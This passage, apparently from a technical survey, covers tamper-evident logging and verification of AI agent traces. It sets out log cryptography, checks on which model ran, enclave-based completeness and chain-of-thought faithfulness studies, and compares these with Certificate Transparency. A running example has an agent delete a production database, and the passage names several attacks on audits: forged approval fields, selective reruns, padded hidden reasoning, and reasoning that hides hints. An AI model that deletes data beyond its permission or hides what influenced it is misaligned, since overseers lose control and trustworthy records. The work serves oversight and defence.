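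Another test, with 20 conversations, replaced very short messages with realistic ones averaging about 21 KB per exchange. Ordinary updates slowed from under 2 ms to about 9 ms. Merging changes from several devices, the slowest operation, went from 4.4 ms to 58.3 ms. SHA-256 can hash all 2.3 MB of the stored text in several milliseconds, which is about the extra time an ordinary update took. Hashing only the new 21 KB would take less than a tenth of a millisecond, so speed is no reason to leave reasoning text out of a log.

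Auditing a trace takes far longer than recording it. Huang and colleagues put a typical TRUST audit at 7.5 seconds when programs and language models do all the checking, including 2.1 seconds to split the reasoning into a graph. A single language model acting as judge takes 5.2 seconds. If a human expert has to check a step, the audit takes one to five minutes. The verdicts are also much less certain than the result of a hash check. TRUST reached 72.4% accuracy across several models and benchmarks.

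### Storage and anchoring

Xing and colleagues report a storage overhead of 0.9%, while the Flight Recorder's log is 88% larger than a plain one. The difference comes mainly from the length of the records. VCT's hashes and signatures took 20,896 bytes in both 20-conversation tests, or roughly 200 bytes per exchange. This was 0.9% of the size of the text when the text was realistic, but 299% when the messages were very short. An agent's log contains both long and short records, so the overhead will be tiny for several pages of reasoning and large for an approval field that reads "none".

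Anchoring on a blockchain costs money as well as space. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test version of Base, a second-layer network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and then settles them there. Each anchor used about 91,800 units of gas, the measure of computation by which these networks charge. The researchers then worked out the price from assumed fees and an assumed exchange rate of $2,500 per ether. For 100,000 events at one event per second, they obtained these costs:

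| Events per anchor | Longest wait for an anchor | Second-layer network | Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The gas figure was measured, but the dollar amounts vary with fees. Even if fees were ten times higher, anchoring once every ten events on the second-layer network would cost about 0.2 cents per event.

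The waiting times assume that the agent keeps adding nodes. The deleted-database trace has only eight, so it would not fill a batch of 100. If the agent stopped after its final report, the batch would stay open and no outsider would have a root that covered the deletion. A harness should therefore also close a batch after a fixed time and before any destructive command.

### What algebraic schemes cost

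Salted hashes require less computation than algebraic methods, though the difference depends on what the developer wants to prove. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) measured hash-based and algebraic versions of the same system. Each agent carries a certificate containing a hash of its list of tools. Before granting access, a verifier hashes the agent's current tools and refuses if the result differs, so the agent cannot add a tool undetected. With SHA-256 and Ed25519 signatures, verification takes 97 µs, but the verifier has to see the entire list. The algebraic version lets the agent prove facts about its certificate without revealing the rest, but verification takes 13.8 ms, about 140 times as long.

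Zhou's more compute-intensive version uses BBS+, a signature scheme that lets the holder reveal some signed fields and hide others, and Groth16, a method of producing short zero-knowledge proofs about arbitrary computations. BBS+ combines the fields in much the same way as a vector Pedersen commitment, but both BBS+ and Groth16 also rely on pairings, an operation on special elliptic curves that takes much longer than exponentiation. The overhead measured for this version is therefore not that of a Pedersen commitment.

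Checking an Ed25519 signature and checking the opening of a Pedersen commitment both mainly involve combining two powers of curve elements, so checking the opening should take no longer than Zhou's 97 µs. That is perhaps a hundred times as long as checking a salted hash of a short field, but still too short for anyone to notice.

Range proofs take more time and space. To verify a 64-bit Bulletproof, the auditor combines about 150 powers, which takes optimized code around a millisecond. Creating the proof takes several times longer. If an agent makes 10,000 paid tool calls and the developer proves each amount separately, the proofs occupy 6.7 MB and take a minute or more to create. A joint proof for 64 amounts takes 1,056 bytes, compared with about 43 KB for separate proofs, but the work still grows with the number of amounts.

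None of these overheads would slow an agent much. In pipelines of 5 to 20 agents making real model calls, Zhou found that the added checks took less than 0.02% of the running time. Even 13.8 ms is under 1% of a two-second model call. The complexity of the algebraic schemes and the quantum threat to Pedersen binding are better reasons than speed to avoid those schemes where a salted hash would do.

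### Which stored hashes hide their contents

Most of the prototypes store hashes without a salt or any other secret value.

| Prototype | What it hashes | Salted? | Can an outsider confirm a guess from the hash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Each event's plaintext | No | Yes, if the event is predictable |
| VCT | Question, answer, metadata and parent hash | No | Yes, with the parent hash and metadata |
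| TRUST | Encrypted nodes | No, but encrypted under a secret key | No, while the key stays secret |
| MemMark | Each memory decision | Yes, with a nonce derived from a secret key | No, while the key and nonce stay secret |
| Ojewale and colleagues' library | Each event and the previous hash | No | Yes |
| Zhou's cheaper certificates | The agent's list of tools | No | Yes |

The Flight Recorder encrypts each event under its own key, so the developer can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But each event record also contains an unencrypted, unsalted digest, which someone without the key could use to confirm a guess about the event's contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues also propose erasing events by destroying their keys, but the digest would still let someone confirm a guess afterward. Adding a 32-byte salt to each event before hashing would solve both problems and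 increase storage by about 6%.

VCT's design includes a nonce among the model settings, but the measured prototype omits it and fixes the settings to a model name and a temperature. The first exchange in a conversation is the easiest to guess because its parent hash is all zeros. Someone who receives that exchange's hash as part of another exchange's inclusion proof could test likely questions and answers against it, using a range of timestamps. A one-word answer to a standard question would be vulnerable to this, though long answers usually would not be.

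The Ojewale library stores events in readable form, and confidentiality is outside its scope. It can store hashes of user requests instead of their text to limit what the log reveals, but this gives little protection to short requests, because an outsider can guess the text and compare the hashes.

MemMark's nonce works as a salt against someone who sees only the commitments. But anyone with a copy of the memory store can read the memories, because the store keeps their text alongside the data used to verify it.

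TRUST has the opposite problem to most of the others. Its hash of an encrypted node reveals nothing useful while the key is secret, but may not bind the developer to one text. TRUST uses AES-256-GCM, one of the ciphers mentioned earlier that allow a single ciphertext to decrypt to two different messages. Making both messages read like natural reasoning would be hard, but making two plausible structured records would be easier if the format had room for some meaningless bytes. The developer could prevent this by including a hash of the random 256-bit key in each leaf. Huang and colleagues use ordinary salted hashes elsewhere, to stop auditors from copying one another's votes.

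### What the detection rates measure

To test for tampering, Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Eight were spread through the log and two were at the end. They ran the verifier after each change and obtained these detection rates:

| Attack | Baseline and Schema | Chain | Merkle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
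| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms, and the chain missed only changes to the final event. The 90% detection rate therefore depends on the choice of ten test positions. The chain would catch an attacker who edited one of the 10,000 events at random 99.99% of the time, but would never catch one who chose to edit the final event.

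A fork is a form of equivocation in which two logs share the same early events but have different later ones. The researchers detected forks by comparing the second log with roots they had already anchored from the first.

The 100% rates mostly follow from a property of SHA-256. In these tests, the attack changes an event but leaves the stored hash unchanged. The verifier hashes the changed event, and the result will differ from the stored hash unless the two collide, which has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. Testing a million positions instead of ten would therefore give the same result. The tests are still useful for finding programming errors, such as a field that the hash does not cover. But they only check the code on a few examples, and are weak evidence of how the system would fare against someone who understands it.

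The same applies to Xing and colleagues' security tests, all of which VCT passed. Their prototype also omits the labels that distinguish leaves from internal hashes in a Merkle tree. Without them, a dishonest developer could present the same hash as either a leaf or an internal hash. Tests that alter stored messages would not reveal this problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested MemMark against a wider range of attacks, nine in all, using two memory systems and three language models. Their verifier distinguishes edited records from missing ones, which helps investigators. Some of the attacks are crude. For example, they simulate a paraphrase by appending the word "PARAPHRASE" in brackets to the record's context. This crudeness doesn't matter for a hash check, because a subtle paraphrase would also change the hash.

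The more informative MemMark results come from tests with missing evidence. When half of the external log was missing, the verifier recovered an average of 51% of the identifier's bits. It recovered all 40 bits when it had only the final memory store. The comparison system recovered none, but it only signed its records and never embedded an identifier. MemMark had little effect on the usefulness of the memories. The average score on questions about ten long conversations fell from 0.2816 to 0.2804.

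An attacker who controls the log would replace the old hashes too. Ojewale and colleagues' verifier recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first mismatch, so it would accept a log that the developer had rebuilt or cut short. They suggest outside timestamps as an option for stronger deployments. Without such an anchor, the library protects mainly against accidents and careless edits.

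A harder test would give the attacker everything a dishonest developer has, including the machine, the signing key and the verifier's source code. The attacker would let the agent delete the database, then change node 5 from "none" to "approved" and rebuild all the hashes and signatures. The verifier would receive the new log and any anchors that had left the machine beforehand. The test would measure how many events the attacker could rewrite unnoticed. With the full Flight Recorder and batches of 100 events, the attacker could rewrite all eight nodes in this example because no anchor would cover them yet. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this window but do not measure it in their detection table.

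Tests should also let the attacker bypass the recorder. If the delete command never reaches the recorder, the remaining events still form a valid log. Testers could measure such omissions by comparing the log with an independent record, such as the hosting provider's list of commands received. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the recorder on hardware that can prove which program it is running, which would make a bypass harder, but they have not built this.

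Privacy also needs an adversarial test. Testers could give an outsider the published records of 1,000 closed events and ask which ones had human approval. The outsider should do no better than someone who had not seen the records if each approval field has a salted commitment, but would get every answer right within seconds if the fields have plain digests.

Finally, the tests that found no false alarms used clean, synthetic logs. Real logs go through crashes, software updates and moves between databases, any of which may change a record's byte encoding. A trial over several months of ordinary use would show how often a log that nobody has tampered with fails the check. If that happens regularly, a developer who has altered a log can plausibly blame the software.

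## Experiments on whether a committed trace is true

A developer can commit to a false record without breaking any of this cryptography, because binding only prevents later changes to a node's text. While the agent is running, the harness can write an invented node 4, commit to it with a fresh salt and send the root to an outside anchor. When a court opens the node two years later, the text will match the commitment, the inclusion proof will lead to the root and the anchor will show the right date.

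An auditor still has to ask who wrote the reasoning, whether the record is complete and whether the text gives the real cause of the action. Researchers have built checks on authorship and completeness, but so far they can only measure how often written reasoning leaves out a real cause.

### Counting hidden reasoning tokens

One test of where reasoning text comes from grew out of a billing problem. Companies that sell access to reasoning models often hide the reasoning but charge for every token of it, a token being a word or part of a word. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, give the example of one benchmark run by OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. A dishonest provider could overstate the count or pad the reasoning with cheap filler. CoIn checks for both while keeping most of the text hidden:

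1. The provider cuts the hidden reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens.
2. It runs an embedding model chosen by the auditor. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar lists. Each token's fingerprint is the embedding of its whole block followed by the embedding of the token alone.
3. It hashes each fingerprint to make a leaf, builds a Merkle tree and gives the auditor the root.
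4. A user who suspects overcharging selects 30% of the blocks and, at random, 10% of the tokens in each. The provider supplies their fingerprints and inclusion proofs.
5. Two small neural networks score relevance. One judges whether the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other judges whether the block has anything to do with the visible answer.
6. If the scores are too low, the user picks another block. The audit ends when a round passes or the blocks run out. In the latter case CoIn flags the provider, and the user can ask to see the reasoning itself.

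The tree is weaker evidence of the token count than it seems, because CoIn repeats the last leaf until the number of leaves is a power of two. A trace of 5,000 tokens gets 8,192 leaves, so a provider could claim 8,192 tokens and produce a valid inclusion proof for each one. To catch this, an auditor would have to notice that the last 3,192 fingerprints are copies of the 5,000th.

Sun and colleagues added various kinds of filler to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about mathematics, code, medicine and general questions, then tested the relevance checks on the result. With three fake tokens for every real one, the audit detected up to 94.7% of padded responses on average. It detected 84.3% when the filler was tokens copied from the same prompt, reasoning or answer. When only 10% of the tokens were fake, detection fell to 40.1%.

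Honest reasoning often fails these tests too. The network that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected 12.1% of genuine blocks, and the other network rejected 17.1% of genuine samples. A language model that reviewed the first network's mistakes also judged 36.7% of the genuine blocks among them to be irrelevant. Some real reasoning apparently has little to do with the answer, which limits how accurate any relevance test can be.

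The larger problem is that a trace's relevance is weak evidence of its origin. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), including several of the same researchers, concede in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* that hashing offers little assurance when the provider controls the whole process. *Token Inflation* (2026) reports that a provider could reuse or invent plausible reasoning blocks and inflate the token count by 1,469% on average without detection.

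An agent trace would be even harder to check this way. The developer could change node 4 from "this could be production, but I will proceed" to "this is staging, so I will proceed" before committing. Both sentences are equally relevant to the deletion, and CoIn cannot identify the true one.

### Guessing CoIn's leaves

CoIn's leaves contain no salt, and an auditor can run the same embedding model as the provider, so someone might be able to recover the hidden text by guessing.

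Before an audit, an outsider would have to guess all 256 tokens in a block exactly, because every leaf depends on the embedding of the whole block. But opening a single token reveals that embedding, which the block's other tokens share, so the auditor can then guess them one at a time.

The auditor can check these guesses against the hashes in the inclusion proofs. Each proof contains the neighbouring leaf and a hash that covers the next two leaves. DeepSeek-R1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the auditor can find the neighbour by computing 128,000 hashes. The next two tokens have about 16 billion possible combinations, which a graphics card can try in seconds. The auditor can therefore use any opened token's proof to recover the other three tokens in its group of four.

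If the user samples 10% of a block at random, about 34% of its tokens fall into a group with at least one opened token. At a block size of 256, an audit of an honest provider exposes 38% of the blocks on average. The auditor could therefore read about 13% of the hidden text, whereas Sun and colleagues put the exposure at under 4%. The attack works only if the auditor can reproduce the provider's embeddings bit for bit, which may not be possible if the two use different hardware.

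A fresh salt in each leaf would prevent this guessing, but the embeddings also leak information. Sun and colleagues gave a language model the exposed tokens, along with Wikipedia passages similar to the exposed block embeddings, and asked it to rebuild the missing text. In 100 mathematics samples, it recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. That would be enough for a competitor to learn what a customer's agent was working on.

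### Checking which model ran

A more direct test of origin is to run the stated model again on the same input. However, graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and one small difference can change a word and then everything after it. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the model's scores for each word instead of the words themselves.

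Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. In IMMACULATE, the provider publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of its model, then returns a commitment to the logits with each response. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after receiving the response. To produce the proof, the provider runs the same sequence of tokens through the committed model and shows how far the model's predictions are from the ones it committed to. Because the replay uses the original tokens, rounding errors cannot make it generate a different sequence.

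The researchers measured the gap as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. These are the proportions of steps at which the gap exceeded 0.1:

| What the provider ran | Claimed model: LLaMA3-70B | Claimed model: Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed model at normal (16-bit) precision | 0.017% | 0.17% |
| The claimed model at 8-bit precision, which is cheaper | 1.7% | 4.8% |
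| A smaller model from the same family | 11% | 28% |

With thresholds set to give at most one false alarm per 100,000 requests, the test caught between 42% and 99% of responses from a smaller model, depending on the model and dataset. It caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of responses generated at 8-bit precision. The researchers extrapolated the false-alarm rate statistically because they had only a few thousand requests.

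Low detection rates are enough to catch a provider that cheats routinely. Guo and colleagues calculate that with 3,000 random audits a day, a provider cheating on a tenth of its requests would have at least a 30% chance of being exposed each day and would almost certainly be caught within a month. Recording the logits reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%.

A court investigating the deleted database needs to check a single run, so these odds do not help it. The developer would have to keep the logits for node 4 and prove that node on request. The logits take up only about 1 KB per token, or 400 KB for 300 words. The proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference, so a node that took ten seconds to write would take one to two and a half hours to prove. The prototype also relies on trusted hardware for this step, an isolated area of an Intel processor that reruns the model and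 attests to the result, so the auditor has to trust Intel.

The method from Anchuri and colleagues, described earlier, uses random paths through a network's internal values. It avoids both the long wait and the special hardware. For the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, the server takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to these values. The proof is about 3.4 MB, and a client can check it in 12 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM, which produces a full zero-knowledge proof, took 388 seconds.

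The method is fast because it checks only a small sample. It could distinguish Llama-2-7B from its chat version, even though their weights differ by only about 5% on average. The researchers also tried to forge internal values that would fit the committed weights, and none of the 3.5 million forged paths came close to passing. But these tests covered only particular attacks on short texts. A single random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting a change to one value in a layer of 4,096. The researchers leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem. Each opened path also reveals some of the model's weights, which a commercial developer would rather keep secret.

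Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, hides the weights and checks every layer by combining the two kinds of commitment. For each layer i, the provider makes a vector Pedersen commitment Bᵢ to the layer's output and adds it to a hash chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ || Bᵢ || i).

A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying the committed weights to the values in Bᵢ₋₁ gives the values in Bᵢ. The hashing happens outside the proof, so the prover doesn't have to prove a SHA-256 calculation for every layer. The chain fixes the order of the layers, but it hashes the Pedersen commitments and not the values inside them, so anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could still forge a proof.

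NanoZK is far from practical for current models. The largest complete layer that Wang measured was 128 values wide and took 94 seconds to prove on an ordinary processor. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 12 layers, each 768 values wide. Wang projects that proving all 12 would take about 14 minutes on one graphics processor or 2 minutes on twelve.

| Method | Largest model measured | Time or work for the provider | What the checker receives | Are the weights hidden? |
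|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | LLaMA3-70B | Up to 1% of throughput, plus 400–900 times inference for each audited request | A result vouched for by hardware | Yes |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 ms to commit | 3.4 MB | Partly |
| zkLLM, as timed by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 KB | Yes |
| Wang | One layer of width 128 | 94 s per layer | About 83 KB for 12 layers | Yes |

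A system can also combine sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial model services, proves a sample of a model's matrix multiplications against weights that the provider committed to when it published the model, without revealing those weights.

### Valid proofs of misleading facts

All of these methods depend on assumptions about who knows what, and when. Luck and colleagues showed how a company can train a model around an auditor's test data. They also examined nine published schemes for certifying a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy. Three were open to this kind of attack, and another three were open to it if the auditor used public data, which the papers describing them suggest doing. Statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not detect the manipulation.

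Their remedy is to test the model on fresh data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The auditor should also not reuse data that the developer has seen. Checks on a single response need similar caution. Wang allows an auditor to save time by verifying only some layers, but warns that a provider who knows which ones can cheat in the others. The auditor must therefore choose the layers after the provider has committed to all of them. Guo and colleagues similarly assume that the provider cannot tell an auditor's requests from a customer's. Otherwise, the provider could run the proper model for the auditor and a cheaper one for everyone else.

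An agent's developer can cheat in other ways that no proof of the computation rules out. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the developer can run the real model on nodes 1 to 3 a hundred times and commit to the version of node 4 that reads best. A proof that the stated model wrote this text would still be valid. The developer could also put an invented configuration file in node 3 and let the model respond to it.

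To prevent selective reruns, an outside party has to supply the randomness. It could send a random number after the developer commits to nodes 1 to 3, and the harness would use that number for every random choice in node 4. The proof would then have to cover those choices too. This adds a network round trip to each step and still does not show that the file in node 3 was real.

### Making the record complete

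Leaving steps out is easier than inventing them, and a log cannot show a step it never received. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a harness's log of its own activity. The log's hash chain inevitably flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The outside log's result depends on its having recorded everything the agent did.

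*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement, in which the infrastructure around an agent must commit evidence of each action to an append-only store before the action can run. The paper concludes that every executed action has evidence. This holds only if the agent cannot act outside that infrastructure.

Trusted hardware can help close other routes. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the machine's owner can switch off but is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In remote attestation, the processor signs a digest of the software that started inside the enclave, so an outsider who knows the right digest can check that a particular harness is running.

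*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes CORDE, a system that uses two such enclaves. One runs the agent and its language model, and the other runs a ledger. Before any data derived from a user's messages leaves the agent's enclave, the agent software sends the ledger the exact contents, the recipient and a stated reason. The software blocks the request unless the ledger confirms that it has stored this record.

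CORDE also has to stop the provider from hiding records afterwards. The ledger numbers each user's records consecutively. When users ask for their records, the ledger signs the latest number along with a random value they have just supplied, so the provider can't pass off an old reply as new. The user then checks that every record up to that number is there. Before sending any data, the user's software checks that the agent's enclave is tied to one particular ledger, identified by its public key. Otherwise the provider could write records to one ledger and show users another.

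Shiina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on an Nvidia H100 processor through 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents make many calls to simulated services such as Amazon and Spotify. Waiting for the ledger took about 43 milliseconds per call and increased the average task time by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. Each of the 13,402 requests that the simulated services received matched a record in the ledger, which is good evidence that the software works in normal operation. The researchers also tested it by making the ledger fail and by altering or removing records, but they did not report an independent attempt to break it.

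In the deleted-database example, this system would have recorded node 6 before the delete command reached the hosting provider. It would not have recorded node 4, because reasoning that stays inside the enclave is not a disclosure. Anchoring all preceding nodes before a delete command runs, as suggested earlier, would cover node 4 too, but the completeness of the record would depend on the harness's own code.

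The auditor needs to trust several parties for any of this to work:

- The hardware makers must have built enclaves that resist the machine's owner, and must correctly certify which chips are genuine.
- Someone must have read the software and confirmed that it has no unrecorded way out. Shiina and colleagues provide an automatic checker for part of this job, but it treats the program that runs the language model as trusted.
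- The authentication system must correctly identify users.
- The provider must keep the ledger running. If too many of its machines crash at once, the ledger's keys and latest state are lost for good.

CORDE does not stop a provider from hiding information in an innocent-looking message. The researchers assume that providers will avoid this because the message stays on record, where someone may later decode it.

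*AI Identity* (2026) points out that an enclave runs whatever code it receives. If the developer wrote a harness that replaces node 4 with a flattering version, the enclave would run that harness and correctly attest to it. With attestation, an auditor therefore has to judge the source code instead of the log, but can at least do so before any accident happens.

Hardware can also help show that a recorded value came from the right source. Gopalakrishna's range proofs cannot show that a committed amount matches the system of record, so Gopalakrishna proposes binding each proof to an attestation. A checker would then know that a specific program had read the amount. So far, Gopalakrishna has tested this only against a mock attestation service.

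### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

Suppose the developer solves all of these problems, so that the stated model wrote node 4, the harness recorded it unaltered and nothing is missing. According to node 4, the agent believed it was working on staging. An investigator still needs to know whether that belief led to the deletion.

Most experiments on this question introduce something to influence a model's answer, then check whether its reasoning mentions that influence. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the evidence as extensive. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often acknowledged such hints less than 20% of the time. Other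 studies have found reasoning models more faithful than ordinary language models, but still far from reliable.

Which text the harness records also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the private reasoning of 12 open-weight models with their visible answers. The study used 498 questions and six kinds of misleading hint, including flattery of the user's opinion and supposed leaks from the grading system. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the visible answer did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

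This is a strong argument for committing to node 4 as well as node 8. A developer who kept only the agent's final report to the user could lose the one place where the model mentioned what had influenced it. But a low divergence rate doesn't necessarily mean the model was honest, since the texts also agree when neither mentions the hint. Some models may also have chosen the suggested wrong answer independently of the hint, in which case there was no influence to report.

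Hints are an artificial test. A model may omit a hint because it is trivial, or mention one it did not rely on. *Lie to Me* (2026), another study of reasoning models, notes that researchers have also found frequent unfaithfulness in more natural settings. It cautions, however, that tests with planted hints measure something narrower than faithful reasoning in general.

In other experiments, researchers change the reasoning itself by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting a mistake, then let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the part they changed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors and finds that the role of written reasoning depends on task difficulty. A model can often bypass a wrong step when it could have solved the problem without writing anything down, but on harder problems the text is more likely to constrain what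 comes next.

It is unclear which of these describes node 4. A model may be able to tell whether an address belongs to staging or production without written reasoning. If so, the paragraph in the trace could explain a choice the model would have made anyway.

Investigators could use the commitments to test this on the actual case. Opening nodes 1 to 3 gives them the inputs that the developer fixed at the time, so nobody can substitute a different configuration file without being detected. They could run the same model on these inputs many times, then change one thing, such as labelling the address "production", and count how often the model still issues the delete command. They could also rewrite node 4 to conclude that the address is in production. If the model still issued the command, its stated belief about the address was probably not the reason.

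Such an experiment gives probabilities about the model's behaviour, not a definite account of one run. It also requires the model version, settings and hidden harness instructions used in the original run. Companies routinely retire old models, and once a company has deleted a model's weights, the model can't be rerun from a commitment to them.

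## Commitments and tamper-evident logs already in use

Researchers ran their prototypes of committed agent logs briefly and mostly on clean data. Other systems have used the same hashes, trees and commitments for years, at far larger scale and sometimes against real attackers. Their history shows how logs fail even when their operators are honest, and how long a false entry can stay public before anyone notices.

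### Who submits, logs and watches in Certificate Transparency

A website identifies itself to browsers with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any website. According to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, an attacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 and issued over 500 fake certificates, which were used to intercept traffic from Iran. Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle-tree logs that has run since 2013.

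Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service called Cert Spotter, explains the process in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025):

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt.
3. The authority puts the receipts in the finished certificate.
4. The browser refuses to load the website unless the certificate has receipts from enough recognized logs.
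5. Monitors download the logs and alert website owners to certificates for their names. They also check that each log only ever adds entries.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs both logs and a monitor, had counted over 17 billion logged certificates by 2025. Its live page for one log, Nimbus2026, shows 5.5 billion entries, with about 610,000 added every hour. An inclusion proof in a tree of that size needs at most 33 hashes, or 1,056 bytes.

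Running a log is much harder than building the tree. Chrome requires 99% uptime, and each log needs a database of 5 to 10 terabytes. Cloudflare said in 2025 that only six organizations were running logs. A newer design serves the log as static files, which are cheaper to store and copy. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt has moved to this design. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) set 28 February 2026 as the shutdown date for Let's Encrypt's older logs.

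The newer logs also add a certificate before issuing its receipt, so the receipt means the certificate is already in the log. This takes a second or two longer than in the original system, where a receipt is only a promise to add the certificate within 24 hours, and a log that crashes may fail to add it in time. An agent's harness that waits for a receipt before running a dangerous command should require one issued after the entry is added.

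Designers of agent logs can also learn from Certificate Transparency 2.0, which Laurie and colleagues specified in 2021 and which never displaced the original version. Ayer calls it dead on arrival, partly because it broke compatibility with existing software. The static-file design, by contrast, let certificate authorities keep submitting certificates as before.

### Misissued certificates that the logs exposed

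In 2015 Google found that the certificate authority Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. The digital-rights group EFF called this the first such case discovered through Certificate Transparency. SSLMate, Ayer's company, reports that Symantec had issued over 100 such "test" certificates for 76 domains. Google then made Chrome reject any new Symantec certificate that was not in the logs. By September 2017 the logs had revealed thousands of misissued certificates, and all the major platforms eventually stopped trusting Symantec.

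The logs also revealed that another authority, WoSign, had backdated certificates. An authority can write any date on a certificate, but it cannot change when an outside log received the certificate. An anchor gives the same protection against a developer who backdates part of a trace.

However, detection depends on someone reading the entries. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* notes that publishing every certificate makes misissuance detectable "at least in principle". A case at Cloudflare shows how far practice can fall short of this. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's public service for looking up internet addresses. Fina said they were tests in which someone had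 entered the wrong address.

Fina had recorded the certificates in the public logs, but Cloudflare missed them for over 18 months. Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, its filters were inadequate, and it had not switched on alerts for all its own domains. After outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025, Cloudflare mishandled two private reports before a message on a public mailing list reached the right team. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

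Users may turn off a log monitor that sends too many alerts. In *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, Cloudflare quotes a customer who turned the feature off after getting "spammed with tons of completely normal certificate renewals". Cloudflare now filters out alerts for certificates it issued for the customer. An agent makes thousands of routine tool calls, so a monitor for agent logs would need similar filters.

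Website owners can spot a false certificate in a Certificate Transparency log because its contents are public and they know which certificates they requested. If an agent log contains only closed commitments to the nodes of a trace, a monitor can check that entries are only added, but it cannot see that a node contains a false approval. Certificate Transparency's success at exposing false certificates is therefore weak evidence that such a log would expose false entries.

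### Why browsers had to enforce logging

A certificate authority could try to hide a bad certificate by leaving it out of the logs, so, as Ayer explained in *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018), Certificate Transparency works only if browsers reject unlogged certificates. Chrome does this for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple for those issued after 15 October 2018.

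Browsers automatically show a warning page when a website's certificate lacks enough valid receipts. In December 2025 Ayer found that 16 authorities had issued such certificates. Many had used logs that some browsers did not yet recognize, and at least one had copied receipts incorrectly. Visitors to the affected websites saw the warning even though nobody had accused the authorities of dishonesty.

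Most software for looking up internet addresses doesn't check that certificates are logged, so it could have accepted the Fina certificates even if they had never appeared in a log. Cloudflare therefore calls their discovery lucky.

For agents, the obvious counterpart of the browser is the service that receives a tool call. In the deleted-database example, the hosting provider could refuse a delete command that arrived without a receipt for node 6. The developer would then have to log the command to get it carried out.

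### How honest logs fail

Certificate Transparency also provides an example of how a log can fail its checks without tampering, a question the agent prototypes left open. In *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017), Ayer reported two signed roots from the same log with no valid consistency proof between them. An outage at Amazon had stopped the log's operator, Venafi, from saving backups. When the log restarted, it restored an old backup and signed a root that conflicted with its earlier history. It served this root to nine monitors for about two minutes.

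Ben Laurie, one of the protocol's designers, argued against disqualifying the log if it still contained every certificate it had accepted. Ayer replied that monitors could no longer verify automatically that the log was append-only, because every program would need an exception for the bad root. In the summary of a 2025 talk, Ayer lists an inconsistent root among the failures that mean a log must be retired.

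A single wrong bit in an entry's hash can permanently break a log. In June 2021, the root that Cert Spotter computed for the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 did not match the log's signed root. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how Ayer traced the mismatch to one entry, then flipped each bit of its hash in turn until one version fitted the tree. The likely cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The log could not be repaired, because the operator could not withdraw the signed root and finding a certificate that matched the wrong hash would have required breaking SHA-256.

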